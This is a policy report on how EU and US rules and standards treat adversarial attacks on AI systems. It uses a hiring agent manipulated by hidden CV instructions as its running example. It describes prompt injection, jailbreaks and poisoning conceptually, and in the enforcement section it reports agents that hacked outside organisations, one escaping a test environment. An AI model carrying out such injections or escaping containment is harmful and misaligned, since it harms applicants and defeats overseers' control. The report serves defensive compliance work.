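The draft separates evasion from prompt injection. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. An image with added noise fits that definition, but a CV with an added sentence of instructions fits it less well. The draft therefore also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, as attacks that use instructions to influence a system contrary to its intended use. If the Commission cites the standard with these definitions, providers will find it hard to argue that Article 15 is unrelated to prompt injection.

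The draft covers some threats in more detail than others, though. The clause on adversarial attacks and model evasion is about three pages long and has a part for each of the five verbs. A single clause of about a page covers threats to generative models, including language models, and it is not divided this way. The provider of an image classifier can therefore use the draft much like a checklist, while the provider of an agent will probably have to work out more for itself, even though agents can do more damage when an attack succeeds.

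The categories also overlap. In the draft, data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves during use, as well as with training data. If the personnel agent searches a database of old applications and finds a CV with a hidden instruction, that CV is an indirect prompt injection and arguably also poisoned data. A provider that considered it under only one category might miss measures listed under the other, such as checking documents before they enter the database.

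It is still unclear whether employees count as attackers. The definition of direct prompt injection refers to "an attacker" and does not exclude authorised users, so it could cover a recruiter who jailbreaks the agent. But the draft's aim, resilience against "unauthorized third parties", comes from the Act, where it is unclear whether that phrase includes employees.

A separate clause on adversarial testing requires the provider to identify the relevant attacks, design and carry out tests, and address what the attacker is assumed to know. The last requirement makes test reports easier to compare. Other clauses cover red-teaming and the events in a system's life that call for new tests.

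### A new start for robustness

Resistance to faults and unusual inputs belongs to a different standard. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body, lists a comment period on that draft ending on 6 January 2026. By July, Luxembourg's data sheet gave Part 2 the title "Transparency" and listed no part for robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for Part 2, still had the old title above an abstract about transparency.

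Robustness now has its own project, Part 5, planned as EN 18229-5. DIN gives a start date of 4 August 2026 but no publication date. It lists accuracy as a separate project, Part 4, with the same start date. Anyone who finds prEN 18229-2 in an older contract or guide should check which subject the author meant.

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. For the robustness standard to be in place by 2 December 2027 on the same schedule, its enquiry would have to begin around the end of 2026, less than five months after the project started. The committee can reuse work from the combined draft, which makes this schedule more realistic, but providers should prepare for a period when they can claim a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity but not for robustness.

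The JRC expects the robustness standard to specify how providers should choose measures and under what conditions they should test them, but not to provide a complete catalogue of techniques or one metric for every system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that this general approach leaves too much open, because robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. A test of the personnel agent might measure whether its ranking of candidates stays the same when their CVs arrive as poor scans, and would have little in common with a test of a medical scanner. The paper proposes several layers of standards, with more specific rules for particular uses, data and models added to the general ones.

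### Processes, measures and thresholds

A standard can prescribe a process (assessing and documenting risks), a measure (removing invisible text) or a performance threshold (no more than 1 in 100 attacks may succeed). A laboratory can check compliance with any of these, but a buyer learns how well the system performed only from compliance with a threshold.

prEN 18282 mainly prescribes a process, with groups of measures to choose from. Its scope promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria. That clause shares a single page with four other headings, however, in a standard meant for systems as different as medical scanners and recruitment agents. It can hardly contain a threshold for each. More probably it tells providers how to set and justify their own, which would match the Act's rule that they test against thresholds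 they have defined in advance.

This is roughly what the JRC recommended. It considered mandating specific measures for every system impossible because threats and countermeasures change constantly. Instead, it wanted standards to define security objectives and how to test whether systems meet them. This argument is convincing against fixed measures but weaker against thresholds, because standards bodies could set a maximum attack success rate for one narrow type of system and one test, and update it regularly. Researchers would first have to agree on the test, however.

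A test laboratory can therefore confirm that a provider followed the steps, repeat the provider's tests and compare the results with the provider's own threshold. It cannot conclude from the standard alone that a system "resists attacks" in general. The draft has no normative references, so it does not make any other document's test method compulsory. International standards might supply some methods, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, but the laboratory and its client would have to choose them.

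The choice of attacks can decide the result. Suppose two laboratories run adversarial tests on the personnel agent. One sends it 50 well-known injections, and none succeeds. The other hires specialists who adapt their attacks to the agent's defences, and 5% of their attempts succeed. Even if the first laboratory's 50 attempts were independent and representative, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, that laboratory would need about 300 attempts without a success, and the claim would hold only for the kinds of attack it tried.

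A useful test report would state the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, the number of attempts, the exact version of the system, and who set the threshold.

### Securing the system around the model

Laboratories also have to decide what to test. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a 2023 Joint Research Centre report by Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues, interprets the Act's requirement as applying to the whole system, not only its model, a view Nolte and colleagues later shared. The report concluded that a provider should assess risks across the whole system and combine established IT security with AI-specific measures.

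According to the report, a system built on a vulnerable model may still comply if other measures reduce the risk enough, but this may not be possible for some high-risk systems that use emerging technology. The JRC repeated the main point in 2024, saying it expected standards to set security objectives primarily for the system, especially where the model cannot be perfectly protected.

The personnel agent shows why this is difficult. Allowing it to write only to addresses that applicants have given would not stop an attacker who is an applicant from getting it to send them the other candidates' scores. A stronger design would let the agent choose between fixed letters and give it no way to add text or attachments, so it could not leak the scores by email. A test of the model alone would not distinguish the two designs, because the model would be equally easy to deceive in both.

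### Showing compliance without a cited standard

Until the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard, a provider has to show directly that its system meets Article 15. Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. If the provider has not applied harmonised standards, the documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted, including any other specifications it used. It must also describe the cybersecurity measures and include signed and dated test reports. Where standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

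Providers of Annex III biometric systems need a notified body to carry out the assessment unless they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. For other Annex III systems, the lack of a standard does not change who carries out the assessment.

A provider might list other specifications, such as international standards, NIST's control overlays (selections of security controls adapted to AI) and ETSI EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and related technologies, based it on a British government code of practice. The standard, dated December 2025, sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal and divides duties among developers, operators and others.

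The standard requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, to check and sanitise data and inputs, and to limit a system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it before deployment. The standard calls for independent testers and treats a major update as a new version that needs new tests. A supplier that replaces the language model inside an agent would therefore have to test again, whether or not the replacement counts as a significant change under the AI Act. Operators must also log what a deployed system and its users do, and check the logs for anomalies.

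EN 304 223 gives buyers a recognised list of duties to put in a contract, but it does not set a maximum attack success rate. Although "EN" marks it as a European standard, it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it under the Act. ETSI did not write it in response to the request for AI Act standards, which went to CEN and CENELEC. A provider can use it as evidence but must still explain how its measures satisfy Article 15.

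### What Spain's supervisor tells providers to document

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, offers more detailed help in a cybersecurity guide that grew out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies work with the authorities to try out compliance. The guide is not legally binding and is meant for providers and deployers to use until harmonised standards are available. Its two running examples are a system that grants public aid automatically and one concerning workplace attendance.

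Under the guide, an organisation should be able to trace each identified risk to a vulnerability, and from there to a control it can demonstrate. The table applies the guide's five steps to the personnel agent.

| Step in the guide | What the agent's provider might record |
|---|---|
| Identify assets and actors | The model, its standing instructions, the mail connection and the scores folder; applicants, recruiters and the model's supplier |
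| Establish how they relate | Applicants write the CVs that the model reads; the agent can open the scores folder and send mail |
| Identify vulnerabilities | The model may follow instructions in a CV and disclose other candidates' scores |
| Define and implement controls | Removal of invisible text, fixed letters to candidates, a recruiter's approval for rejections |
| Review the controls periodically | Dates and results of repeated injection tests, including after each change of model |

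An authority can use such a file to ask precise questions and spot gaps, such as when a provider lists hidden instructions as a vulnerability but has no control or test for them. The steps do not determine whether the controls are strong enough, so a provider could fill in every row with weak tests. AESIA also warns against treating its list of threats as complete, because new attacks will appear.

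The guide lists ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security, among the references that providers can already apply. The JRC considers that family of standards most relevant to the IT infrastructure under an AI system and expects AI-specific attacks, such as evasion, to need separate coverage. A supplier asked about prompt injection can use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to document how it manages information security, but would still need to provide its injection tests.

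## What must makers of general-purpose models do in the EU?

The EU AI Act places separate duties on the makers of the language models inside products such as recruitment tools. These duties began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 applies to the tools' providers. They deal mainly with large-scale harm and theft of the model, so they give a tool's provider only limited help against prompt injection.

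### Which models pose a systemic risk

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many systems. Every maker of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Makers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

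The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

Because this definition is hard to apply directly, the Act uses computing power as a first test. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The maker must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific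 Panel of independent experts. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

These criteria measure how powerful and widespread a model is, but not how vulnerable it is to attack. A small model that follows every hidden instruction may therefore fall outside the extra duties, even though a recruitment tool built on it is still high-risk.

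### The four duties in Article 55

Under the European Union's *Article 55*, the maker of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
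- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The cybersecurity duty resembles Article 15 but mainly protects the model itself from theft and tampering. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV neither steals nor alters the model. Recital 115 makes the duty's scope slightly less clear, because it says cybersecurity should take into account "circumvention of safety measures", which could describe a jailbreak.

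Resistance to hostile prompts falls mainly under the evaluation and mitigation requirements. The adversarial testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks. A maker therefore clearly has to test whether a jailbreak can extract help with a biological weapon, but it is much less clear that the maker has to test whether a line in a CV can raise an applicant's score.

### Safeguards and jailbreak tests in the Code of Practice

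Until a harmonised standard exists, makers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks.

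Safeguards against these risks must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains a model, often on a small set of examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Whether safeguards are sufficient depends partly on how the maker releases the model, since anyone who can download a model can also retrain it.

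Signatories must test whether the safeguards work as planned and whether people can get round them. The more a maker's safety case depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. For example, a maker must try hard to break a model's refusals if they are all that stops it from giving real help with a weapon, but lighter tests may be enough if the model lacks the knowledge anyway. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and the chapter describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

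The chapter does not set a maximum attack success rate. Each maker defines its own measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin in case safeguards fail, and justifies the result. This makes results as hard to compare as they are under Article 15.

The chapter also does not mention prompt injection. A maker might still have to test for it, because evaluations must reflect the expected use of the model, including its access to tools. A maker has a reasonable case for leaving ordinary injection out of its systemic-risk assessment, because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and prompt injection works on weaker models too. However, one could argue that injection is a systemic risk because a weakness in one popular model affects every product built on it.

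### Outside evaluators and protection against theft

Both the maker's own staff and independent external evaluators must test a model before release. Samwald and colleagues waive the external testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the maker searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the maker must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

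After release, the maker must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the similar-safety exception. Comparing the two versions can show how much the safeguards contribute. The maker may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

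Under the commitment on security, makers must plan for threats that include a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The measures include encrypting the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), limiting who can access them, vetting staff, and checking training data for tampering. A model is exempt if a more capable one is freely available for download, because stealing it would give a thief little advantage. That makes sense for theft, but an exempt model may be just as vulnerable to hidden instructions as any other.

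### Reports to the AI Office

By the time a model goes on the market, the maker must give the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, include any available reports from outside evaluators, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the maker must normally update the report every six months. The maker publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive details.

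The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline after the maker learns of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

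If a hidden instruction (a prompt injection) made a recruitment agent disclose thousands of applicants' files, the leak could qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach or a breach of fundamental rights. The maker's full report to the AI Office would then have to cover the inputs used and any safeguards that failed.

### Who has signed

In early August 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list.

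A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Samwald and colleagues state that even adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Not every company on the list carries out the tests described above, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

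The Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines with the same maximum as those for breaching Article 15. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

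The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also require the maker to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. In adversarial testing, a maker that saw the attacks could train the model against those particular ones. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding.

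The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions cover how makers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

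In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. One agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before release. The outcome could determine how far the AI Office can supervise models still in development. However, the reported incidents concern the agents' own behaviour, not adversarial inputs.

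A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The steps reported so far are milder, and the Commission describes technical discussions with makers as its first tool of choice. Its capacity is also limited. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

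### A hiring tool built on a vulnerable model

Suppose a software company builds the personnel agent on a model it accesses through an online interface. The company's tests show that hidden text in a CV can make the model raise the applicant's score or disclose other candidates' scores. Once the high-risk rules apply, three parties have duties.

| Party | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; if it poses a systemic risk, also meet Article 55 | AI Office |
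| Provider of the hiring tool | Make the whole system resilient under Article 15, test it and state the tested level in the instructions | National authorities |
| Employer | Use the tool according to its instructions and assign people to oversee it | National authorities |

The tool's provider is therefore responsible for how its product handles hostile CVs, even though the weakness is in another company's model. That company does not break the Act merely by selling a model vulnerable to prompt injection.

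Article 53 requires the maker to give the tool's provider enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's intended tasks, its input formats and how it interacts with other software, but not attack success rates. A known tendency to follow hidden instructions is arguably a limitation that the provider must know about to comply with Article 15. The maker could reply that the problem is common knowledge and that a general warning is enough, which would leave the provider without figures.

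Signatories also commit to keeping their documentation up to date and providing relevant information, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, the detailed test results go to the AI Office, and the tool's provider may see only a summary. Makers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this part of Article 53.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the two companies is more promising, because the provider could use it to ask for injection test results, a fixed model version and notice of any change. A small company may still struggle to get more than a large maker's standard terms.

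The provider can fix part of the problem alone. If the software gives the model one application at a time and no access to other candidates' scores, a hidden instruction cannot make the model disclose those scores.

The inflated score is harder to prevent because the model has to read the CV and its output is the score. Suppose the model follows 5% of hidden instructions and a filter removes 90% of them before the model reads the CV. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed. An applicant who writes the instruction in ordinary visible text may get past the filter, which raises the success rate back to 5%. The provider can have a recruiter check the scores, but a recruiter who sees only the top ten may not notice which applicants were wrongly left out.

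The provider cannot retrain the model to resist such text without access to its parameters. If the remaining risk is too high, the provider has to choose another model or keep the tool off the market.

A provider that cannot get the information it needs can complain to the AI Office, which Mätzler notes has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the provider before closing them without a decision against the model's maker. The complaint must concern a breach of the maker's duties, so it suits missing documentation better than a model that follows instructions in a CV.

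## What does NIST ask for, and how binding is it?

NIST is a research and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It cannot fine a supplier or keep a product off the market. Most of its publications on AI security are voluntary, but federal agencies adopt some of them as rules and buyers write them into contracts. The publications range from broad goals for any organisation to individual security controls for federal computer systems.

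### Security in the AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is the broadest of these publications. NIST released it in January 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers the system's context and risks, "Measure" covers tests and metrics, and "Manage" covers the response to the risks. Each function lists outcomes, and the organisation decides how to achieve them.

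The framework also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "secure and resilient". According to NIST's chapter on these characteristics, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a resilient system can withstand unexpected events or changes in its use, and degrades "safely and gracefully" when necessary. Security includes resilience and adds ways to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks. NIST lists adversarial examples among the common security concerns. The chapter does not mention prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form of it a few weeks after the framework came out.

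NIST's description is wider in one respect than Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which refers to "unauthorised third parties". NIST includes "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model, so an employee who jailbreaks a system clearly counts. Broad wording is easier in a voluntary document because nobody faces a fine for falling short of it.

NIST treats robustness separately, under "valid and reliable", and defines it as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. A supplier that promises robustness in this sense is mainly promising steady performance in unfamiliar conditions, so a buyer worried about attackers should ask for security and resilience by name.

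Two outcomes under "Measure" deal with testing. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Under Measure 2.7, it evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Neither includes a pass mark, because NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement in each context. If two organisations tested the same office agent and both found that 2% of hidden instructions succeeded, one could deploy it and the other reject it, and both would have achieved Measure 2.7 as long as they documented the evaluation.

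NIST is revising the framework, so a contract that cites it should give the version.

### Prompt injection in the Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, defines direct and indirect prompt injection and notes that researchers have used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on another machine. The profile consists largely of suggested actions, each with a code that links it to one of the framework's outcomes.

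Action MS-2.7-007 is the most direct, calling for red-teaming to assess resilience against prompt injection, adversarial examples and several other attacks. MS-2.6-007 calls for regular evaluation of ways to circumvent a system's safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. MS-4.2-001 calls for adversarial testing at regular intervals, and MS-2.7-009 calls for regular checks that security measures still work. The supplier of the office agent could follow these actions by hiding instructions in test emails before release and repeating the tests on a fixed schedule.

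The profile also covers attacks that succeed, as do most of the five verbs in Article 15. Under MS-2.6-005, an organisation verifies that the system can monitor its own outputs and recover when it detects a security problem. MG-2.4-004 calls for criteria for switching the system off. Under MG-2.3-001, incident response plans should include contact details for the other companies involved, so that the provider of a hiring tool, for example, knows whom to call at the model's maker after a leak.

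For components from other companies, MG-3.1-001 suggests that an organisation apply its own risk tolerances and controls rather than rely only on the model maker's judgement of what is safe enough. It can do this through its purchasing process, for example, or by filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

The actions do not specify how rigorous the tests must be. MS-2.7-007 does not set the number of attacks to try, how much the attackers should know or what attack success rate is acceptable. GV-1.3-002 does call for minimum thresholds that a system must meet before deployment. But NIST links that action to weapons information, false content and dangerous content, not to information security, the category that contains prompt injection. An organisation can still set a threshold for prompt injection, but a supplier that sets none has not departed from the profile.

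NIST also says that not every action applies to every organisation. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the supplier also lists the actions it took and hands over the test results.

NIST wrote the profile under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation made little difference to organisations that use the profile, because its actions had always been voluntary.

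### An index of attacks and defences

NIST's reference work on adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, indexes the attacks an organisation needs to know about to test a system's security. It separates attacks on predictive models from attacks on generative ones, sorts them mainly by the attacker's aim and gives each an identification number. For example, evasion is NISTAML.022, direct prompt injection is NISTAML.018 and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015.

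The index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because the same technique can block a system, falsify its output or leak data. The hidden email in the office is an attack on privacy. A more specific entry, NISTAML.039, covers attacks that make a system leak information from the resources it can access, such as making an email assistant forward messages to an attacker's inbox.

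A buyer, a supplier and a laboratory can use these numbers to refer to the same attack without relying on words such as "robust". The numbers do not show how difficult an attack is or how much harm it would do. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because they consider this specific to each organisation and use.

They find three classes of defence against evasion promising:

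- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data.
- Randomised smoothing makes a prediction from many noisy copies of an input and picks the most likely answer.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that certain changes to an input cannot alter the output.

All three require extra computing power and involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

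The mathematical guarantees from smoothing and verification cover only the kinds and sizes of change that the defender has specified, and real attackers may make other changes. For example, a guarantee against slight changes in pixel values would not cover a cropped logo. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating the best possible change to each pixel, as researchers do.

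Defences against prompt injection include training a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, using a second model to detect attacks, and removing or marking instructions in outside text. None of these gives full protection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. Designers could, for instance, use several models with different permissions. In an office, one model could read incoming emails without access to any tools, while another could use the tools without ever seeing the text of the emails.

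A buyer who accepts this advice needs to know how often injections succeed and what an agent could do after one does.

### The limits of known defences

Making a model more robust can make it less accurate, and Vassilev and colleagues doubt that anyone can maximise both at once. A designer may be able to improve both for a while, but eventually more of one means less of the other, and the organisation has to choose. It might accept more attacks on a spam filter to lose fewer legitimate messages, but accept more errors in a building access system to stop more attacks.

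Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Prompt injection detectors can also fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. In the earlier hiring tool example, the filter cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 5% to 0.5%, assuming that the filter and the model fail independently. If the filter instead misses half of the instructions that fool the model, 2.5% succeed.

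Formal verification could provide firmer assurance, but it is expensive. In fields such as avionics and cryptography, organisations use it mainly where regulations require it, and researchers have not yet extended it to the largest neural networks.

Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers often cannot compare test results for different defences, because they lack reliable benchmarks and make different assumptions. An evaluation also measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and may miss some that an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. Vassilev and colleagues recommend continuing to evaluate models after deployment.

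In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For a buyer, this means that a single test on delivery is not enough, however strict it is.

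### "Super intelligence" and the new draft on agents

Since autumn 2026, federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told departments and agencies to make the change. The new term also covers ordinary systems, such as a model that predicts when a machine will need repair. NIST has not changed its older documents, so both terms are in use.

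The change also affected names. NIST's project on security controls for AI, formerly COSAiS, is now COSIS. CAISI appears as CAISSI in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). In NIST's security catalogue, however, "SI" has long stood for "System and Information Integrity" rather than super intelligence. That family of controls includes SI-10, which covers checking inputs.

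On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of their reference work, numbered SP 2400-102e2026. The 2025 edition had only a short passage on agents, which described research on their security as in its early stages. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the new draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and includes a separate index of such attacks.

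A separate index could help buyers of agents, because the 2025 numbers are more precise about how an attacker reaches the model than about what the agent then does with its tools. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the numbers and definitions may still change. Until the final version appears, it is safer for a contract to cite the 2025 edition and describe the agent's tools in its own words.

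The incident readiness practices are less relevant to adversarial inputs because the definition of incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA use for them excludes actions directed by an attacker, for example through prompt injection.

### From outcomes to controls

NIST also publishes a Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, which covers all kinds of computer systems. Its six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies that framework to both the security of AI systems and the use of AI for cyber defence.

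Several of these functions resemble the five verbs in Article 15. A company that sells an agent in both the EU and the US could therefore organise much of its evidence once for both, but following NIST's profile gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Like the AI Risk Management Framework, the profile is organised by outcomes, so an organisation still has to find measures that achieve them.

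SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, is more specific. A control is a single requirement, such as giving each user only the access they need. Many controls have optional enhancements, shown as numbers in brackets, and some have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a check. Its companion, SP 800-53B, groups controls into baselines for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

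A control overlay adapts controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an organisation can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set any values the controls leave blank. NIST uses this method for AI because AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure, and many organisations already have staff and procedures for applying and assessing these controls. The method's weakness is that NIST wrote most of the catalogue for software that separates instructions from data, which language models do not do.

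### How NIST adapts an existing control

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI. It covers predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants' CVs. The CV screening resembles the work of the personnel agent discussed earlier, but uses a predictive model to estimate each candidate's chance of success.

NIST starts with the attacks described in the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues and matches them to controls. It assumes the organisation has already implemented the moderate-impact baseline, then tailors the selected controls to the AI system.

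For example, the general version of control RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, leaves the frequency of scans to the organisation. The outline specifies that the organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. Under the added guidance, scans should take account of machine-learning software, specialised libraries and model files. An organisation that replaced its CV-screening model would therefore scan again, even if the next routine scan was months away.

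This kind of scan mostly finds known software flaws. It would not show whether a carefully worded CV can fool the model. NIST links RA-05 to poisoning attacks, not to evasion.

The outline works through 11 controls and enhancements as examples. NIST adds explanatory guidance to all 11 and sets a value for RA-05, but it does not change any of the requirements themselves. Four of the 11 relate to evasion: analysing the impact of changes (CM-04), threat modelling (SA-11(02)), quality metrics (SA-15(01)) and reusing information about threats (SA-15(08)). They concern how people analyse and develop a system, and none of them would stop a hostile input to a running system.

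Quality metrics come closest to a pass mark. NIST suggests that they can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails the organisation's own metrics. This resembles the AI Act's rule that providers test against thresholds they set in advance. A public body that uses the overlay could define the metrics itself rather than leave them to the supplier, but it would need to know enough about attacks to choose sensible metrics.

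The examples cover only part of the planned overlay. NIST lists almost 50 other candidate controls, including input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15) and penetration testing (CA-08), but has not yet explained how to adapt them.

### No overlay for agents yet

NIST proposes overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI development. Under the January plan, the last volume in the series covers both kinds of agent. NIST intended to publish full drafts of an overview and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026, and to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

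NIST's project appears to be behind schedule. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, the newest text listed was still the January outline, and there was no draft for agents. CAISI's 2026 request for information on agent security, and its tests in which attackers hijacked agents, could supply material for the volume on agents. The request only collects comments and does not oblige anyone to secure an agent.

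Organisations that already use agents have to adapt the controls on their own. NIST's delay matters more for agents than for predictive models, because an agent can act on a hostile input before anyone reviews its output.

### Five controls for the office attack

The table applies five existing controls to the office attack, in which hidden text in an email makes an agent send out a file. The middle column shows which attacks NIST links to these controls in its January outline, where all the links are for predictive AI. The uses in the last column are inferred from each control's purpose and do not come from NIST.

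| Control | NIST's own link to attacks | Possible use in the office (not NIST's mapping) |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | None yet; NIST lists it only as a candidate | Remove hidden text from emails before the model reads them |
| AC-06, least privilege | Data and model poisoning | Let the agent read mail, but not open the shared drive or send files |
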